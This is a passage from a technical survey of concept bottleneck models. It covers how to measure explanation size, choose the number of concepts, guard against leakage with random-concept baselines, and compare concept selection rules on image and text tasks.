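*Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* proposes the number of contributing concepts, or NCC, to measure how many concepts a single prediction relies on. A concept's contribution to a class is the absolute value of its score times its weight for that class. For each input and class, one finds the smallest number of concepts whose contributions make up at least a share τ of the total, usually 95%. NCC is the average of these numbers over all inputs and classes.

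Suppose a restaurant chain routes complaints either to the kitchen or to the service manager, using five yes/no concepts with these weights:

| Concept | Kitchen | Service |
|---|---|---|
| "says the food was cold" | 2 | 0 |
| "says the food was undercooked" | 2 | 0 |
| "found a hair in the food" | 2 | 0 |
| "says the waiter was rude" | 0 | 2 |
| "complains about a long wait" | 0.1 | 2 |

The model has five concepts and six nonzero weights, so NEC is 3. To compute NCC, take four complaints and code yes as 1 and no as 0:

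| Complaint | Count for kitchen | Count for service |
|---|---|---|
| Cold food, long wait | 1 | 1 |
| Undercooked food | 1 | 0 |
| Rude waiter, long wait | 1 | 2 |
| Hair in the food | 1 | 0 |

In the first complaint, cold food alone supplies 2 of the 2.1 points for the kitchen, just over 95%, so the long wait doesn't count. The average of the eight counts is 0.875. Averaging only over the predicted class, which the paper also allows, gives 1.25.

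NCC depends on how the answers are coded. If "no" is coded as −1 instead of 0, halving the weights and adjusting the intercepts keeps every prediction the same, but each "no" now contributes as much as a "yes", and NCC rises to 2.5. Standardizing the scores has the same effect. A "no" should count if the reader will see explanations such as "doesn't mention cold food".

NCC has the advantage of not limiting the vocabulary directly. With three classes, an NEC of 5 allows at most 15 concepts in the whole model. With a yes/no label and one weight per concept, NEC is the number of concepts. A spam filter might need 60 concepts to cover all kinds of spam, although two or three are enough to explain why it blocked a particular message. Such a filter could meet a limit of 5 on NCC but not on NEC.

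Showing only the top concepts of a large model shortens the explanation, but the hidden concepts still affect the prediction, so this is not a substitute for a small model. *ConSim* (2025), a method for testing explanations, starts from as many as 500 concepts and shows only those whose importance exceeds 0.05. Srivastava and colleagues tested how much such hidden concepts matter by deleting all but the five largest weights per class from several bird classifiers. This changed 49% of the predictions of the model by Oikarinen and colleagues and 81% of LaBo's, but only 0.12% for a model trained to have an NEC of 5.

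### Reading an accuracy-size curve

The usual way to choose a size is to plot held-out accuracy against the number of concepts. Yang and colleagues did this for LaBo in 2022, averaging over 11 image datasets. The last column, calculated from their results, shows how many points each additional concept per class was worth when all the training images were available:

| Concepts per class | 1 labeled image per class | 16 per class | All images | Gain per added concept |
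|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.89% | 69.61% | 78.95% | – |
| 5 | 52.54% | 75.62% | 83.83% | 1.22 |
| 10 | 58.00% | 77.43% | 84.66% | 0.17 |
| 25 | 61.72% | 79.04% | 85.26% | 0.04 |
| 50 | 63.03% | 79.10% | 85.71% | 0.02 |

With all the data, the curve flattens between 5 and 10 concepts per class, and the next 40 add only about one point. But even the smallest model, in the first row, uses 1,000 concepts on ImageNet.

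With one labeled image per class, going from 10 to 50 concepts improves LaBo's result by five points, even though adding concepts usually increases overfitting when labels are scarce. The likely reason is that LaBo's initial weights link each concept to the class for which GPT-3 wrote it, so extra concepts add prior knowledge. An ordinary regression on a few labeled texts starts without these links and will usually do better with fewer concepts.

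Averages also hide large differences between tasks. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models*, measured accuracy at several sizes on three image datasets:

| Concepts | Faces (attractive or not) | Birds (200 species) | LAD (objects with 256 attributes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 79.4% | 40.9% | 7.8% |
| 16 | 79.5% | 63.2% | 14.6% |
| 32 | 79.5% | 71.8% | 35.4% |
| 64 | – | 73.2% | 67.3% |
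| 128 | – | – | 94.6% |
| All | 79.6% (40) | 73.2% (112) | 97.9% (256) |

The face task needs no more than eight concepts, whereas LAD needs well over 100. A text task with two classes is more likely to need only a few, like the face task, unless each class covers many different situations.

Useful concepts can remain after the curve flattens, as the late jump of forward selection in the running example showed. On news topics, *AnyBottle* needed about 63 features to reach 90% of its final accuracy and only about one more to reach 95%. The curve is therefore worth extending well past the first bend. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2025), which compares ways of discovering concepts in image models, treats a plateau as a natural choice for the number of concepts. But for several of the methods it tested, adding concepts barely improved the explanations or made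 them worse, so their curves had no such plateau.

Small differences along the curve may also be noise. Since all the models make predictions for the same held-out texts, one can compare them text by text. If one model is right and the other wrong on 5% of 1,000 texts, the difference in accuracy has a standard error of √(0.05/1000), or 0.7 points. If both models are 90% accurate, treating their accuracies as independent would give a standard error of about 1.3 points, which would make real differences harder to detect.

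Comparing curves from different papers requires the same measure of size. In *Flexible Concept Bottleneck Model*, Du, Dou and colleagues (2025) compared image classifiers at an average NEC of about 27 to 33. They measured 64.6% accuracy on CIFAR-100 for the method of Oikarinen and colleagues, while Srivastava and colleagues measured 56.5% for the same method at an NEC of 5. Much of that gap probably comes from the difference in NEC, although the setups may differ in other ways.

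### Why large sets can mislead

Accuracy usually rises with the number of concepts even if the concepts are meaningless. Wang and Paschke tested this on CIFAR-10 with nonsense phrases, each made of one to five words drawn at random from an English word list. They scored the images on the phrases by CLIP similarity and trained a linear classifier on the scores:

| Random phrases | Accuracy |
|---|---|
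| 8 | 63.5% |
| 16 | 72.0% |
| 32 | 84.0% |
| 64 | 89.8% |
| 128 | 91.3% |
| 512 | 92.6% |

A linear classifier applied directly to the CLIP embeddings reached about 94.6%, and guessing would give 10%. Someone who saw only the 89.8% might conclude that the 64 concepts describe animals and vehicles well.

The explanation is that a similarity score is a weighted sum of the embedding's coordinates. Enough different sums determine all the coordinates. Suppose a text embedding had just two coordinates, f for food and s for service, and two nonsense phrases had the embeddings (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6). Their scores would be

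a = 0.6f + 0.8s and b = 0.8f − 0.6s

Then 0.6a + 0.8b = f, so a classifier can recover the food coordinate exactly from two phrases unrelated to food. The weights 0.6 and 0.8 would look like evidence that the phrases matter.

Suppose a text's embedding z has d coordinates and the k concept embeddings are the rows of a matrix M, so the text's concept scores are Mz. A linear classifier on the embedding computes w·z, and one on the scores computes v·Mz. The two agree on every text if Mᵀv = w. This equation has a solution v for every w if M has d linearly independent rows. Random rows almost always meet this condition when k is at least d.

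With fewer concepts, the scores can reproduce only part of w. For random directions, that part contains k/d of the squared length of w on average. Srivastava and colleagues prove the corresponding limit on the expected squared error:

error ≤ λ(1 − k/d)‖w‖² for k < d, and 0 for k ≥ d

Here λ is the largest variance of the embeddings in any direction. The limit falls linearly as the number of concepts grows, and reaches zero when there are as many concepts as coordinates.

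Real accuracy rises much faster than this limit suggests. The CLIP embeddings have 512 coordinates, so with 64 phrases the limit is still 87.5% of its starting value, yet the classifier's accuracy is within five points of that of the full embedding. Real embeddings vary mostly along a few directions, and a classifier can rank the right class first without reproducing exact values. With 512 phrases, the classifier should in theory match the full embedding, but it remained two points below, perhaps because the phrases' embeddings are too similar for training to separate them well.

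These measurements come from images, but the algebra applies to any embedding. For example, the DBpedia pool has 476 concepts, more than the number of coordinates in a 384-dimensional text embedding.

### The random-concept baseline

The remedy is to report the accuracy of random concepts at the same size. Wang and Paschke did this for LaBo on five image datasets. The last column, calculated from their results, shows how much of the gap between random phrases and the full embedding the real concepts closed:

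| Dataset | Concepts | Random phrases | LaBo's concepts | Full embedding | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 60 | 89.2% | 90.9% | 94.6% | 32% |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 68.5% | 71.0% | 77.5% | 27% |
| Human actions | 202 | 79.2% | 84.6% | 95.0% | 35% |
| Birds | 400 | 52.2% | 65.1% | 71.7% | 66% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 400 | 68.8% | 69.9% | 75.3% | 17% |

On Tiny ImageNet, a classifier using 400 carefully selected concepts is only about one percentage point more accurate than one using nonsense. Its accuracy is therefore no evidence that the concepts' meaning matters, although the classifier could still rely on their meaning and happen to do about as well.

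A random baseline should go through the same selection as the real concepts. Srivastava and colleagues built a layer of 512 random directions for a bird classifier and let a sparse fit choose among them, with an NEC of 5. With an ordinary image network in place of CLIP, the random layer was 68.9% accurate, while the named concepts of Oikarinen and colleagues reached 53.5% at the same NEC. Using few concepts per class therefore doesn't rule out leakage if the fit can choose from hundreds of candidates. For text, a fair baseline for ten concepts selected from 300 is ten phrases selected by the same rule from 300 random ones.

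*Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* compares its own concepts with random words for classifying birds. Its concepts are clearly better at an NCC of 3 to 5, but at 10 or more the random words do about as well. The paper also identifies a form of leakage that a small NCC can't prevent. The original VLG-CBM trains each detector with positive examples only from the class for which a language model proposed the concept, so the detector learns to recognize the class, whatever the concept's name. With random words as names, VLG-CBM matched the black-box network at an NCC of about 1.5. Anyone who trains detectors for text should therefore label each concept on texts from all classes.

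A different model structure can also reduce leakage. Wang and Paschke's own classifier is a decision tree in which each branching point has its own small set of concepts, so no step of a prediction can combine all the scores. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 91.6% with 60 real concepts in total, but only 76.5% with 60 random phrases.

### What yes/no answers prevent

Recovering an embedding requires the exact scores, and rounding them to yes or no destroys most of that information. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) demonstrates this on artificial data designed so that the concepts are unrelated to the label. A classifier using graded scores was still highly accurate, but with yes/no scores its accuracy fell to nearly 0.5, the level of guessing.

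*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) turns this difference into a measure:

leakage = H(label | yes/no scores) − H(label | yes/no and graded scores)

H is the uncertainty about the label that remains once the scores are known. Leakage is zero if the graded scores don't reduce H any further. By this definition, a model that uses only yes/no scores can't leak, and *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) also treats such models as free of leakage.

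Rounding concept scores to yes or no limits leakage but doesn't eliminate it. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) reports that even a modest number of meaningless yes/no concepts can carry more information about the data than one might expect. Ten yes/no concepts can form 1,024 different patterns, and similar inputs tend to get similar patterns.

Answers from a language model have another advantage over rounded similarities, which is that nonsense concepts produce useless columns. If you ask whether a restaurant review mentions "river bright stone", the answer is no for practically every review, so the column is nearly constant. Rounding a similarity score at its median would give half the reviews a yes. However, this makes nonsense phrases too weak a baseline for testing yes/no answers. A better baseline uses concepts from an unrelated task that still apply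 to a fair share of the texts, such as "mentions a number" or "contains a question".

A quick check for graded scores is to round them, refit the classifier and compare its accuracy. A large drop is a warning sign, but it can also have a legitimate cause, since strong praise for the food predicts a higher rating than mild praise.

### How many concepts people can use

The most direct evidence comes from *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022). The researchers recruited 125 people online, most with little knowledge of machine learning. Each participant saw ten photographs of scenes, and those in the concept groups marked which concepts were present. The interface turned their answers into scores for four classes, and the participants guessed which class the model had predicted. A comparison group saw example images instead of concepts.

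| Explanation | Concepts recognized | Median time per image | Prediction implied by the answers was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 s | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 s | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 s | 63.6% |
| Example images | – | 11.6 s | 60.0% (participants' own guesses) |

With more concepts, people took longer per image but spent less time on each concept (2.2 seconds with 8 concepts, 1.4 seconds with 32). They also missed more of the concepts that were present.

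Participants then chose between explanations with 4 to 64 concepts, knowing how often each one explained the model's predictions correctly. The most popular choice was 16 concepts (33%), followed by 8 (28%) and 32 (21%). Only 6% chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using fewer than 32.

That limit reflects preferences more than performance, since prediction accuracy hardly changed between 8 and 32 concepts. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) cites the study as showing the highest accuracy with 8 concepts, and most of its own explanations are that short. But with about 30 people per group and standard deviations of 22 to 27 points, a difference of one or two points could easily be due to chance.

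The task was also harder than reading a text classifier's output, because the classifier normally supplies the concept scores. The recognition figures apply more directly to an auditor who checks every score against the text.

A newer study, *Explainable Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems* (2025), found a preference for brevity at much smaller sizes. Its 130 participants compared explanations of a scheduling decision that cited two people's preferences with ones that cited three or four. They preferred the shorter explanations, and the preference was stronger when the longer one cited four. This suggests leaving out anything unnecessary, but it doesn't establish a maximum number of concepts. Neither study varied the number of concepts in a text classifier, so it is best to test a few sizes on the people who will use the model. *ConSim* uses language models in place of human users,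 which makes it easier to try many sizes before such a test.

### Models that work with any prefix of the list

Instead of choosing a single size, Chen and colleagues put the concepts in a fixed order and train one model to predict from the first 8, the first 16 and so on. They order the concepts with the minimum redundancy and maximum relevance rule, which here ranks a concept by its mutual information with the label minus its average mutual information with the concepts already placed. In the standard version, each size has its own linear layer, and training minimizes the sum of their errors plus the error in the concept scores. A more compact version shares one set of weights across all sizes and ignores the weights for concepts beyond the chosen size, so it can use any number of concepts. Its accuracy on birds is slightly lower, at 38.3% instead of 40.9% with 8 concepts and 71.3% instead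 of 71.8% with 32.

If the concept matrix for a text task is already complete, the standard version offers little, because fitting a separate regression for each size is quick. Joint training is useful when the detectors are being trained at the same time. Shared weights can help in either case, because the explanation built from the first eight concepts stays the same when a reader asks for more concepts.

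The drawback is that no single order is best at every size. In the running example, a list that starts with the best single concept, "praises the food" (A), can't also start with the best pair, "lists several faults" (D) and "is long and detailed" (E). If we treat the scores as normally distributed, the rule used by Chen and colleagues gives the order A, C, D, B, E, with E last because it overlaps so much with D. The first four concepts then have an R² of 0.375, compared with 0.688 for the four that forward selection finds.

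A person can also work through such a list, correcting wrong concept scores until the prediction is right. Chen and colleagues prove that the expected number of concepts to check grows only with the logarithm of the list's length. The proof assumes that if each level has r times as many concepts as the one before, the chance of having to go one level further shrinks by the same factor. On birds, they estimate that this chance is multiplied by 0.96 per level. If levels double in size, it would have to be multiplied by 0.5, and at 0.96 the work grows almost in proportion to the list's length. The saving in practice may therefore be much smaller than logarithmic growth would give.

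### A procedure for choosing k

These steps combine held-out accuracy, the random baseline and reading effort:

1. Decide what people will read, and set a ceiling. If they read the whole model, limit the total number of concepts, with 32 as an outer limit and 8 to 16 as a reasonable target. If they read only single predictions, limit NCC and allow a larger vocabulary.
2. Run the selection rule at about eight sizes, including one or two above the ceiling. Choose any penalty and refit the weights using only the training texts, then measure accuracy on held-out texts.
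3. Repeat this with random concepts, using the same pool size, scoring method and selection rule. Average over at least ten random pools.
4. Apply the one-standard-error rule to the sizes within the ceiling, taking the standard error from the text-by-text comparison.
5. Check the gap to the random concepts at that size. If it is small, try fewer concepts or yes/no scores before trusting the explanations.
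6. Measure the final model once on texts that played no part in these steps.

In this invented example, the ceiling is 20 concepts and the standard error of each difference from the best allowed size is 0.7 points:

| Concepts | Held-out accuracy | Random concepts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83.5% | 63.0% | 20.5 |
| 8 | 86.9% | 68.5% | 18.4 |
| 12 | 87.8% | 73.5% | 14.3 |
| 20 | 88.3% | 80.0% | 8.3 |
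| 40 | 88.9% | 85.5% | 3.4 |

The best allowed size is 20, and 12 is within 0.7 points of it, so k is 12. Using 40 concepts would add 1.1 points of accuracy, but random concepts would then do nearly as well as the selected ones. At two seconds per concept, auditing 200 predictions would also take almost four and a half hours with 40 concepts, compared with 80 minutes with 12.

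## How the selection rules compare on accuracy, length and redundancy

The procedure for choosing k works with any selection rule, but two rules can select very different concepts at the same k. Determining which rule is better requires a comparison that changes only the rule, and few published comparisons do this.

### What a fair comparison keeps constant

A fair comparison gives every rule the same candidate pool, concept scores, budget, final classifier and tuning effort. Budgets are easy to mismatch. LaBo uses 50 concepts per class, or 10,000 for 200 bird species, so its accuracy is weak evidence of how well its rule would do with 400 concepts in total.

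The final classifier's effect on these comparisons is easy to overlook. *LLM4FS* (2025), a study on tabular data, compares about a dozen ways of choosing columns, keeping between 10% and 100% of them. For nearly all of these methods, it fits a logistic regression with a squared (L2) penalty to the chosen columns. Only the lasso keeps its own L1-penalized model, so its results depend on both how well it selects columns and how much it shrinks their weights.

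Retraining a model on the selected concepts can affect accuracy more than the selection rule does. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* ranks concepts by their average activation across the class names. On pictures of birds, a model retrained on the top 50 concepts was 38.6% accurate. When the researchers deleted all other concepts from the full model without retraining it, accuracy was 10.1%. A model retrained on 50 random concepts was 10.9% accurate, so comparing it with the model that wasn't retrained would wrongly favor random selection.

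Tuning can also bias the comparison if only one rule is tuned. Suppose a rule has five equally good settings whose measured accuracies vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.7 points. On the tuning texts, the highest-scoring one will look about 0.8 points better than it is, on average. Testing on separate texts removes this bias, but the tuned rule still keeps any real gain from tuning.

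*When Do LLMs Help with Feature Selection?* (2026) comes close to an ideal comparison on tabular data. It uses separate training, validation and held-out data on 18 datasets and controls for the number of columns selected. With that control, meaningful column names substantially helped a small language model choose columns for regression. The effect on classification was smaller and varied between datasets.

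### Measuring redundancy

Accuracy and length are easy to measure, but redundancy needs a definition. For names, a useful one comes from *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025), which applies it to the neurons of a network. For each selected concept, find the highest cosine similarity to any other selected concept, then take the average:

name redundancy = (1/k) Σᵢ max cos(cᵢ, cⱼ), with the maximum over all j ≠ i

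The formula averages each concept's highest similarity to another concept, so a single pair of paraphrases noticeably raises the score even in a long list. Suppose that one pair among ten concepts has a similarity of 0.95 and every other pair has 0.30. The average over all 45 pairs is only 0.31, while the formula gives 0.43.

The same paper warns that concepts with similar meanings may have different functions. "Zebra stripes" and "fish stripes" are close in meaning, but a model that has to recognize both animals may use them very differently. Redundancy therefore also needs a measure based on the scores.

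The simplest measure of redundancy is the average absolute correlation between the selected columns. *Gated Concept Adapters*, a text system, reports a correlation-based redundancy of 0.25 for a version trained only to predict emotions. Its experiments vary the training loss, not the selection rule. Chen and colleagues use mutual information instead. If "praises the food" and "calls the food delicious" are each true of half the reviews, their correlation of 0.90 corresponds to 0.71 bits of mutual information, out of a possible 1.

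A more intuitive measure is the effective number of concepts. Let λ₁, …, λₖ be the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix of the selected columns. They give the variance of the standardized scores along k perpendicular directions, and they add up to k. Then

effective number = exp( −Σᵢ (λᵢ/k) ln(λᵢ/k) )

The result is k if no two columns are correlated and 1 if all columns are copies of each other. For two concepts with correlation r, the eigenvalues are 1 + |r| and 1 − |r|. For A and B, the eigenvalues are 1.90 and 0.10, or 95% and 5% of the total, so their effective number is 1.22.

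Like the determinant, the effective number reflects overlap among several concepts at once. For example, the compound "slow or rude service" and the two simple complaints together have an effective number of 2.06.

Random scoring errors make concepts look less redundant than they are. If the language model gets 5% of the answers wrong at random in both columns, the measured correlation between A and B falls from 0.90 to 0.73, and their effective number rises to 1.49. Redundancy figures are therefore comparable only if they come from the same scorer.

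### The running example, rule by rule

With a budget of two concepts, the rules in the running example choose four different pairs. The last column shows how much R² falls without the less useful concept in each pair.

| Pair | Rules that choose it | R² | Name redundancy | Effective number | Smallest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | Ranking by correlation; the first two concepts on the L1 path; submodular objective with w = 10 | 0.255 | 0.95 | 1.22 | 0.005 |
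| A, C | Forward selection; orthogonal matching pursuit; L1 path after deduplication | 0.313 | 0.50 | 1.99 | 0.063 |
| A, D | Submodular objective with w = 1 | 0.308 | 0.30 | 2.00 | 0.058 |
| D, E | Backward elimination; ranking by L1 weight at a penalty of 0.05; exhaustive search | 0.375 | 0.40 | 1.18 | 0.317 |

The most accurate pair, "lists several faults" (D) and "is long and detailed" (E), also has the most redundant scores. It counts as fewer concepts than the two paraphrases, A and C, although the names of D and E have less in common.

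The smallest loss distinguishes the two cases, because removing B loses almost nothing, while removing either D or E loses most of what the pair explains. Overlap in the scores is wasteful only if the classifier can do without one of the concepts, and we can't tell that from the correlation between columns.

The same thing happens with four concepts. The first four on the L1 path (A, B, C and D) have an effective number of 3.11, and the four from forward selection (A, C, D and E) have 3.07. The two sets are about equally redundant by this measure, but R² is 0.375 for the first and 0.688 for the second, so it would be a mistake to rank the rules by redundancy alone.

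### Small budgets and few labels

The direct comparisons of selection rules for concept bottleneck models are all on images. In the largest, Yang and colleagues tested LaBo's submodular rule against four simpler ones, averaging over 11 datasets. Each rule picked 50 concepts per class:

| Rule | 1 labeled image per class | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | All images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 59.24% | 64.71% | 70.42% | 74.07% | 78.29% | 85.06% |
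| Similarity to the class | 54.59% | 61.42% | 67.17% | 72.66% | 77.32% | 84.88% |
| Coverage only | 59.73% | 65.93% | 70.82% | 74.71% | 78.90% | 85.60% |
| Discriminativeness only | 60.99% | 66.49% | 70.93% | 74.81% | 77.90% | 85.31% |
| Submodular (both) | 63.03% | 67.79% | 71.88% | 76.08% | 79.10% | 85.71% |

The submodular rule beat random selection by 3.8 points with one example per class and by 0.65 points with all the data. With all the data, coverage alone was 0.11 points behind the combined rule, a gap too small to matter. Somewhat larger gaps are also uncertain in the few-label settings, because the paper's main results list the same method at 63.35% with one example per class, 0.3 points above the figure in this comparison.

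Random selection is a strong baseline here because it draws from phrases that GPT-3 wrote about that class. Picking the phrases most similar to the class did worse than random selection in every column, probably because the top phrases tend to mean the same thing.

Only the submodular objective had weights to tune for each dataset and amount of data. For ImageNet, these weights were tuned on the same images used to measure the reported accuracy. Some of the submodular objective's advantage may therefore come from tuning.

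A better selection rule can halve the list of concepts without lowering accuracy, even where it adds less than a point at a fixed size. Comparing this table with LaBo's results at smaller budgets shows that 25 concepts per class from the submodular rule beat 50 random ones at every amount of training data. With all the training images, accuracy is 85.26% with the 25 selected concepts per class and 85.06% with the 50 random ones. In *AnyBottle*'s ablation on images, the full method also kept fewer concepts than random selection and was more accurate.

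The budget itself can decide the winner. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* compared its ranking with random selection on 200 bird species, retraining the model each time:

| Concepts | Accuracy, ranked | Accuracy, random | Images covered, ranked | Images covered, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 38.6% | 10.9% | 44.8% | 22.6% |
| 100 | 48.1% | 24.3% | 58.9% | 46.6% |
| 200 | 60.2% | 65.5% | 82.9% | 85.4% |
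| 300 | 70.7% | 72.4% | 88.6% | 94.2% |

An image is covered if at least one selected concept is marked as present in it. At every size, the set that covered more images was also more accurate. Ranking was far ahead at 50 concepts, mainly because more than three quarters of the images had none of the randomly chosen concepts. At 200, random selection was ahead by 5.4 points. On ImageNet, ranking's lead shrank from 4.6 points with 500 concepts to 0.4 with 2,000, and random selection was ahead by 0.6 points with 3,000.

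The table has only one random result per size and no measure of spread, so the smaller differences may depend on the random draw. The lead at 50 concepts is too large to be explained this way. It is also consistent with LaBo's poor results with similarity, because LaBo picks the phrases closest to one class, which tend to be paraphrases of each other, while this ranking averages over all classes and so favors concepts that many of them share.

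The reconstruction rule in *Concepts from Representations* also had its clearest lead with few concepts. The choice of rule should matter most for small sets, such as the ten concepts in a text classifier.

### L1 against a submodular objective

LaBo's comparison doesn't include L1. Wang and Paschke did test it, in their decision tree with four branching points. At each branching point, every rule picked the same number of concepts from that point's candidates:

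| Rule | CIFAR-10 | Human actions | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 81.25% | 81.79% | 57.54% |
| Similarity to the images | 83.79% | 80.85% | 52.08% |
| Coverage only | 79.31% | 77.51% | 61.63% |
| Submodular | 87.18% | 83.29% | 59.71% |
| L1, ranked by weight | 92.26% | 85.44% | 65.79% |

L1 performed best on all three datasets, scoring 2 to 6 points higher than the submodular rule. Selecting by similarity was again worse than selecting at random on two of the three.

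Both studies rank the submodular rule above random selection, so they disagree less than their conclusions suggest. They conflict only over selecting by coverage alone, which beat random selection throughout LaBo's experiments but lost to it on two datasets here. One possible reason is that LaBo covers the descriptions of a single class, while a branching point in the tree pools the descriptions of many classes. The most representative concepts in that pool may be general ones that don't separate the branches.

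The tree could explain much of L1's lead over submodular selection. In Wang and Paschke's comparison of LaBo with random phrases, LaBo was an ordinary flat model with the same total budgets. Submodular selection was 1.3 to 5.4 points more accurate in that flat model than in the tree, and came within 1.4 points of L1 in the tree. Testing L1 in a flat model with the same pool and budget would settle the question, but that comparison is missing.

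The experiments also differ in how many concepts they kept and how much labeled data they used. The tree had 60 to 400 concepts in total, while LaBo's default budget on the same datasets is 500 to 10,000. Wang and Paschke also used full training sets. L1 has to estimate a weight for every candidate, which is hard with one labeled image per class, the setting where LaBo's rule helped most. L1 could therefore be the right choice when there is plenty of labeled data, and LaBo's rule when there is very little.

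The two studies also use "submodular" for different objectives. LaBo rewards low entropy across classes, while Wang and Paschke describe their version as augmented with mutual information. Wang and Paschke ran L1 with the same options on every dataset, so those options gave it no tuning advantage. But they adjusted the tree's shape and the division of concepts between branching points for each dataset, presumably while using L1, and then used the same structure for the other rules, which may have favored L1.

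The table also doesn't show how much results vary between runs. Elsewhere in the paper, the same L1 system averages 91.59%, 84.60% and 65.68% over three runs, up to 0.8 points below the table's figures. L1 would still lead on all three datasets with these averages, though only slightly on human actions. Random baselines can vary much more. In two experiments with 60 nonsense phrases and four branching points, the averages over three runs were 71.9% and 76.5%.

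Finally, part of L1's advantage might come from information leakage, since the scores are graded CLIP similarities. Repeating the comparison of rules on a pool of random phrases would show how much accuracy each rule can get from leakage, but neither study did this.

### What human raters found

Higher accuracy doesn't guarantee that a concept's scores match its name. Yang and colleagues had three people rate each of the five highest-weighted concepts for 20 classes in each dataset. Factuality is the share of ten images from the class that, according to the raters, the concept describes. Groundability is the same share for the ten images that CLIP scores highest on the concept.

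| Measure | Submodular selection | Random selection |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 24.0% | 22.8% |
| Groundability | 14.1% | 22.5% |
| Not visual | 4.8% | 5.6% |
| Nonsensical | 8.0% | 9.6% |
| Unknown vocabulary | 10.2% | 10.5% |

If the standard deviation of ratings across concepts is 30 points, the difference between the two columns has a standard error of about 1.3 points for the first two measures. Chance could then easily explain the gain in factuality, but not the loss in groundability. Yang and colleagues suggest that their rule picks more specific concepts, which are harder for CLIP to recognize. On ImageNet alone, however, the submodular rule did better on both measures.

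A rule that rewards discriminativeness selects concepts by their scores, regardless of their names. It can prefer a concept because CLIP responds to something other than the named concept that happens to separate the classes. A language model's errors in scoring text can have the same effect if they depend on the label. Random selection doesn't favor such concepts, so a comparison of rules should include human checks of the scores for the concepts each rule selects.

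### What exists for text

No published study appears to have compared the classifiers produced by L1, forward selection and a submodular objective on the same pool of named text concepts. The closest text studies vary the selection rule but use the selected concepts for something other than building a classifier.

Xie and colleagues selected criteria for a language model that judges answers, and Wang, Shang and Zhong grouped texts without labels. Karkehabadi and colleagues compared a ranking with an ordering that had access to the expert criteria, so their comparison can't show which practical rule is best.

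*CalibratedRubric* (2026) selects test items for evaluating language models, using a greedy rule with a submodular objective. The rule beat random selection in every group of tasks, and all the reported 95% intervals for the difference exclude zero. For items about high-risk constraints, it scored 0.801 (the area under a curve), compared with 0.379 for random selection. It needed 43 to 273 items, while random selection needed 142 to 1,226. This is strong evidence that selection can shorten a list of text criteria, but a good test item separates strong models from weak ones, which is different from predicting a label.

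Different rules can also select mostly different columns. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) looks for neurons in a language model that predict false answers. At most 25% of the neurons selected with an L1 penalty were also among the top-ranked ones under a squared penalty. Of the 22 neurons that L1 selected across three datasets, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with other neurons, so most had near-substitutes that another rule could select instead. A pool with many paraphrases also contains near-substitutes, and two rules that select mostly different concepts from it may still predict equally well.

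The image results are therefore the best available guide to accuracy, but they may not carry over to text. The image tasks have ten to 1,000 classes, apart from a few with fewer, and use graded similarity scores. A typical text task has a handful of classes and can use yes/no answers, which allow less leakage.

### A protocol for a comparison on text

A study that fills this gap would be affordable, because it can reuse one concept matrix for all rules. For each dataset:

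1. Generate 300 candidates and filter them once. Keep one version of the pool with paraphrases and one without, since L1 and coverage rules react strongly to them.
2. Score all candidates on 2,000 training texts with yes/no answers from one language model. At 20 questions per prompt, this takes 30,000 calls. The 2,000 test texts need scores only for concepts that at least one rule selects.
3. Draw 20 training samples each of 50, 250 and 1,000 texts, and give every rule the same samples.
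4. Run ranking by correlation, both ways of selecting with L1, forward selection with and without swaps, a submodular objective, and coverage without labels. Add at least 20 random selections per sample.
5. Let each rule try five settings, using cross-validation within the training sample to choose among them. Rules without a setting of their own can try five deduplication thresholds.
6. Select 3, 5, 10 and 20 concepts, and refit the same logistic regression with a small squared penalty on every selection.
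7. Repeat the whole procedure with concepts from an unrelated task, to see how much accuracy each rule can get from irrelevant columns.

For three concepts and a numerical label such as a star rating, an exhaustive search can find the set that fits the training texts best. A pool of 300 concepts contains 4,455,100 sets of three, and a linear regression on three columns needs only their correlations with each other and with the label. Comparing each rule's set with the best one shows how much of the possible fit the rule misses on those texts.

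The report should give each rule's accuracy at each budget and the number of concepts it needs to reach a fixed accuracy, such as 95% of the full pool's accuracy. For redundancy, it should list the name measure and the effective number, which describe how much the concepts overlap. It should also list the smallest loss on test texts from removing one concept, which shows whether the classifier needs that concept.

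The test set has to be large enough to detect the expected differences in accuracy. If only one of two classifiers is right on 5% of the texts, and they otherwise are both right or both wrong, the difference in their accuracy has a standard error of 0.5 points on 2,000 test texts, so a difference of one point is just detectable. The comparison also needs several datasets, because a rule may suit one pool by luck. If two rules were equally good, the chance of a given rule winning on all of six datasets would be 1 in 64.

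## Testing whether the selected concepts are stable and real

Any selection rule returns a list that depends on the sample of texts it was given. Before relying on the list, one should check whether another sample would yield the same concepts, whether the concepts predict the label better than chance, and whether they measure what their names describe or something correlated with it. A concept can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, "calls the food delicious" predicts the rating, but another sample may yield its paraphrase "praises the food" instead.

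### Selection by chance

Suppose all 300 candidate concepts in a pool are unrelated to the label, and we score them on 200 texts. Each concept's correlation with the label then varies around zero with a standard error of about 0.07, and the largest of the 300 correlations is typically about 0.2 in absolute value. An ordinary significance test gives that concept a p-value of about 0.002, which is misleading because the test assumes that we chose the concept before looking at the labels. Searching through 300 unrelated concepts normally produces a p-value that small.

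The errors add up when a model uses several such concepts. A regression on the ten best of the 300 would have an R² of about 0.25 on the same 200 texts. On new texts, its squared errors would be about 20% larger than those from always predicting the average rating.

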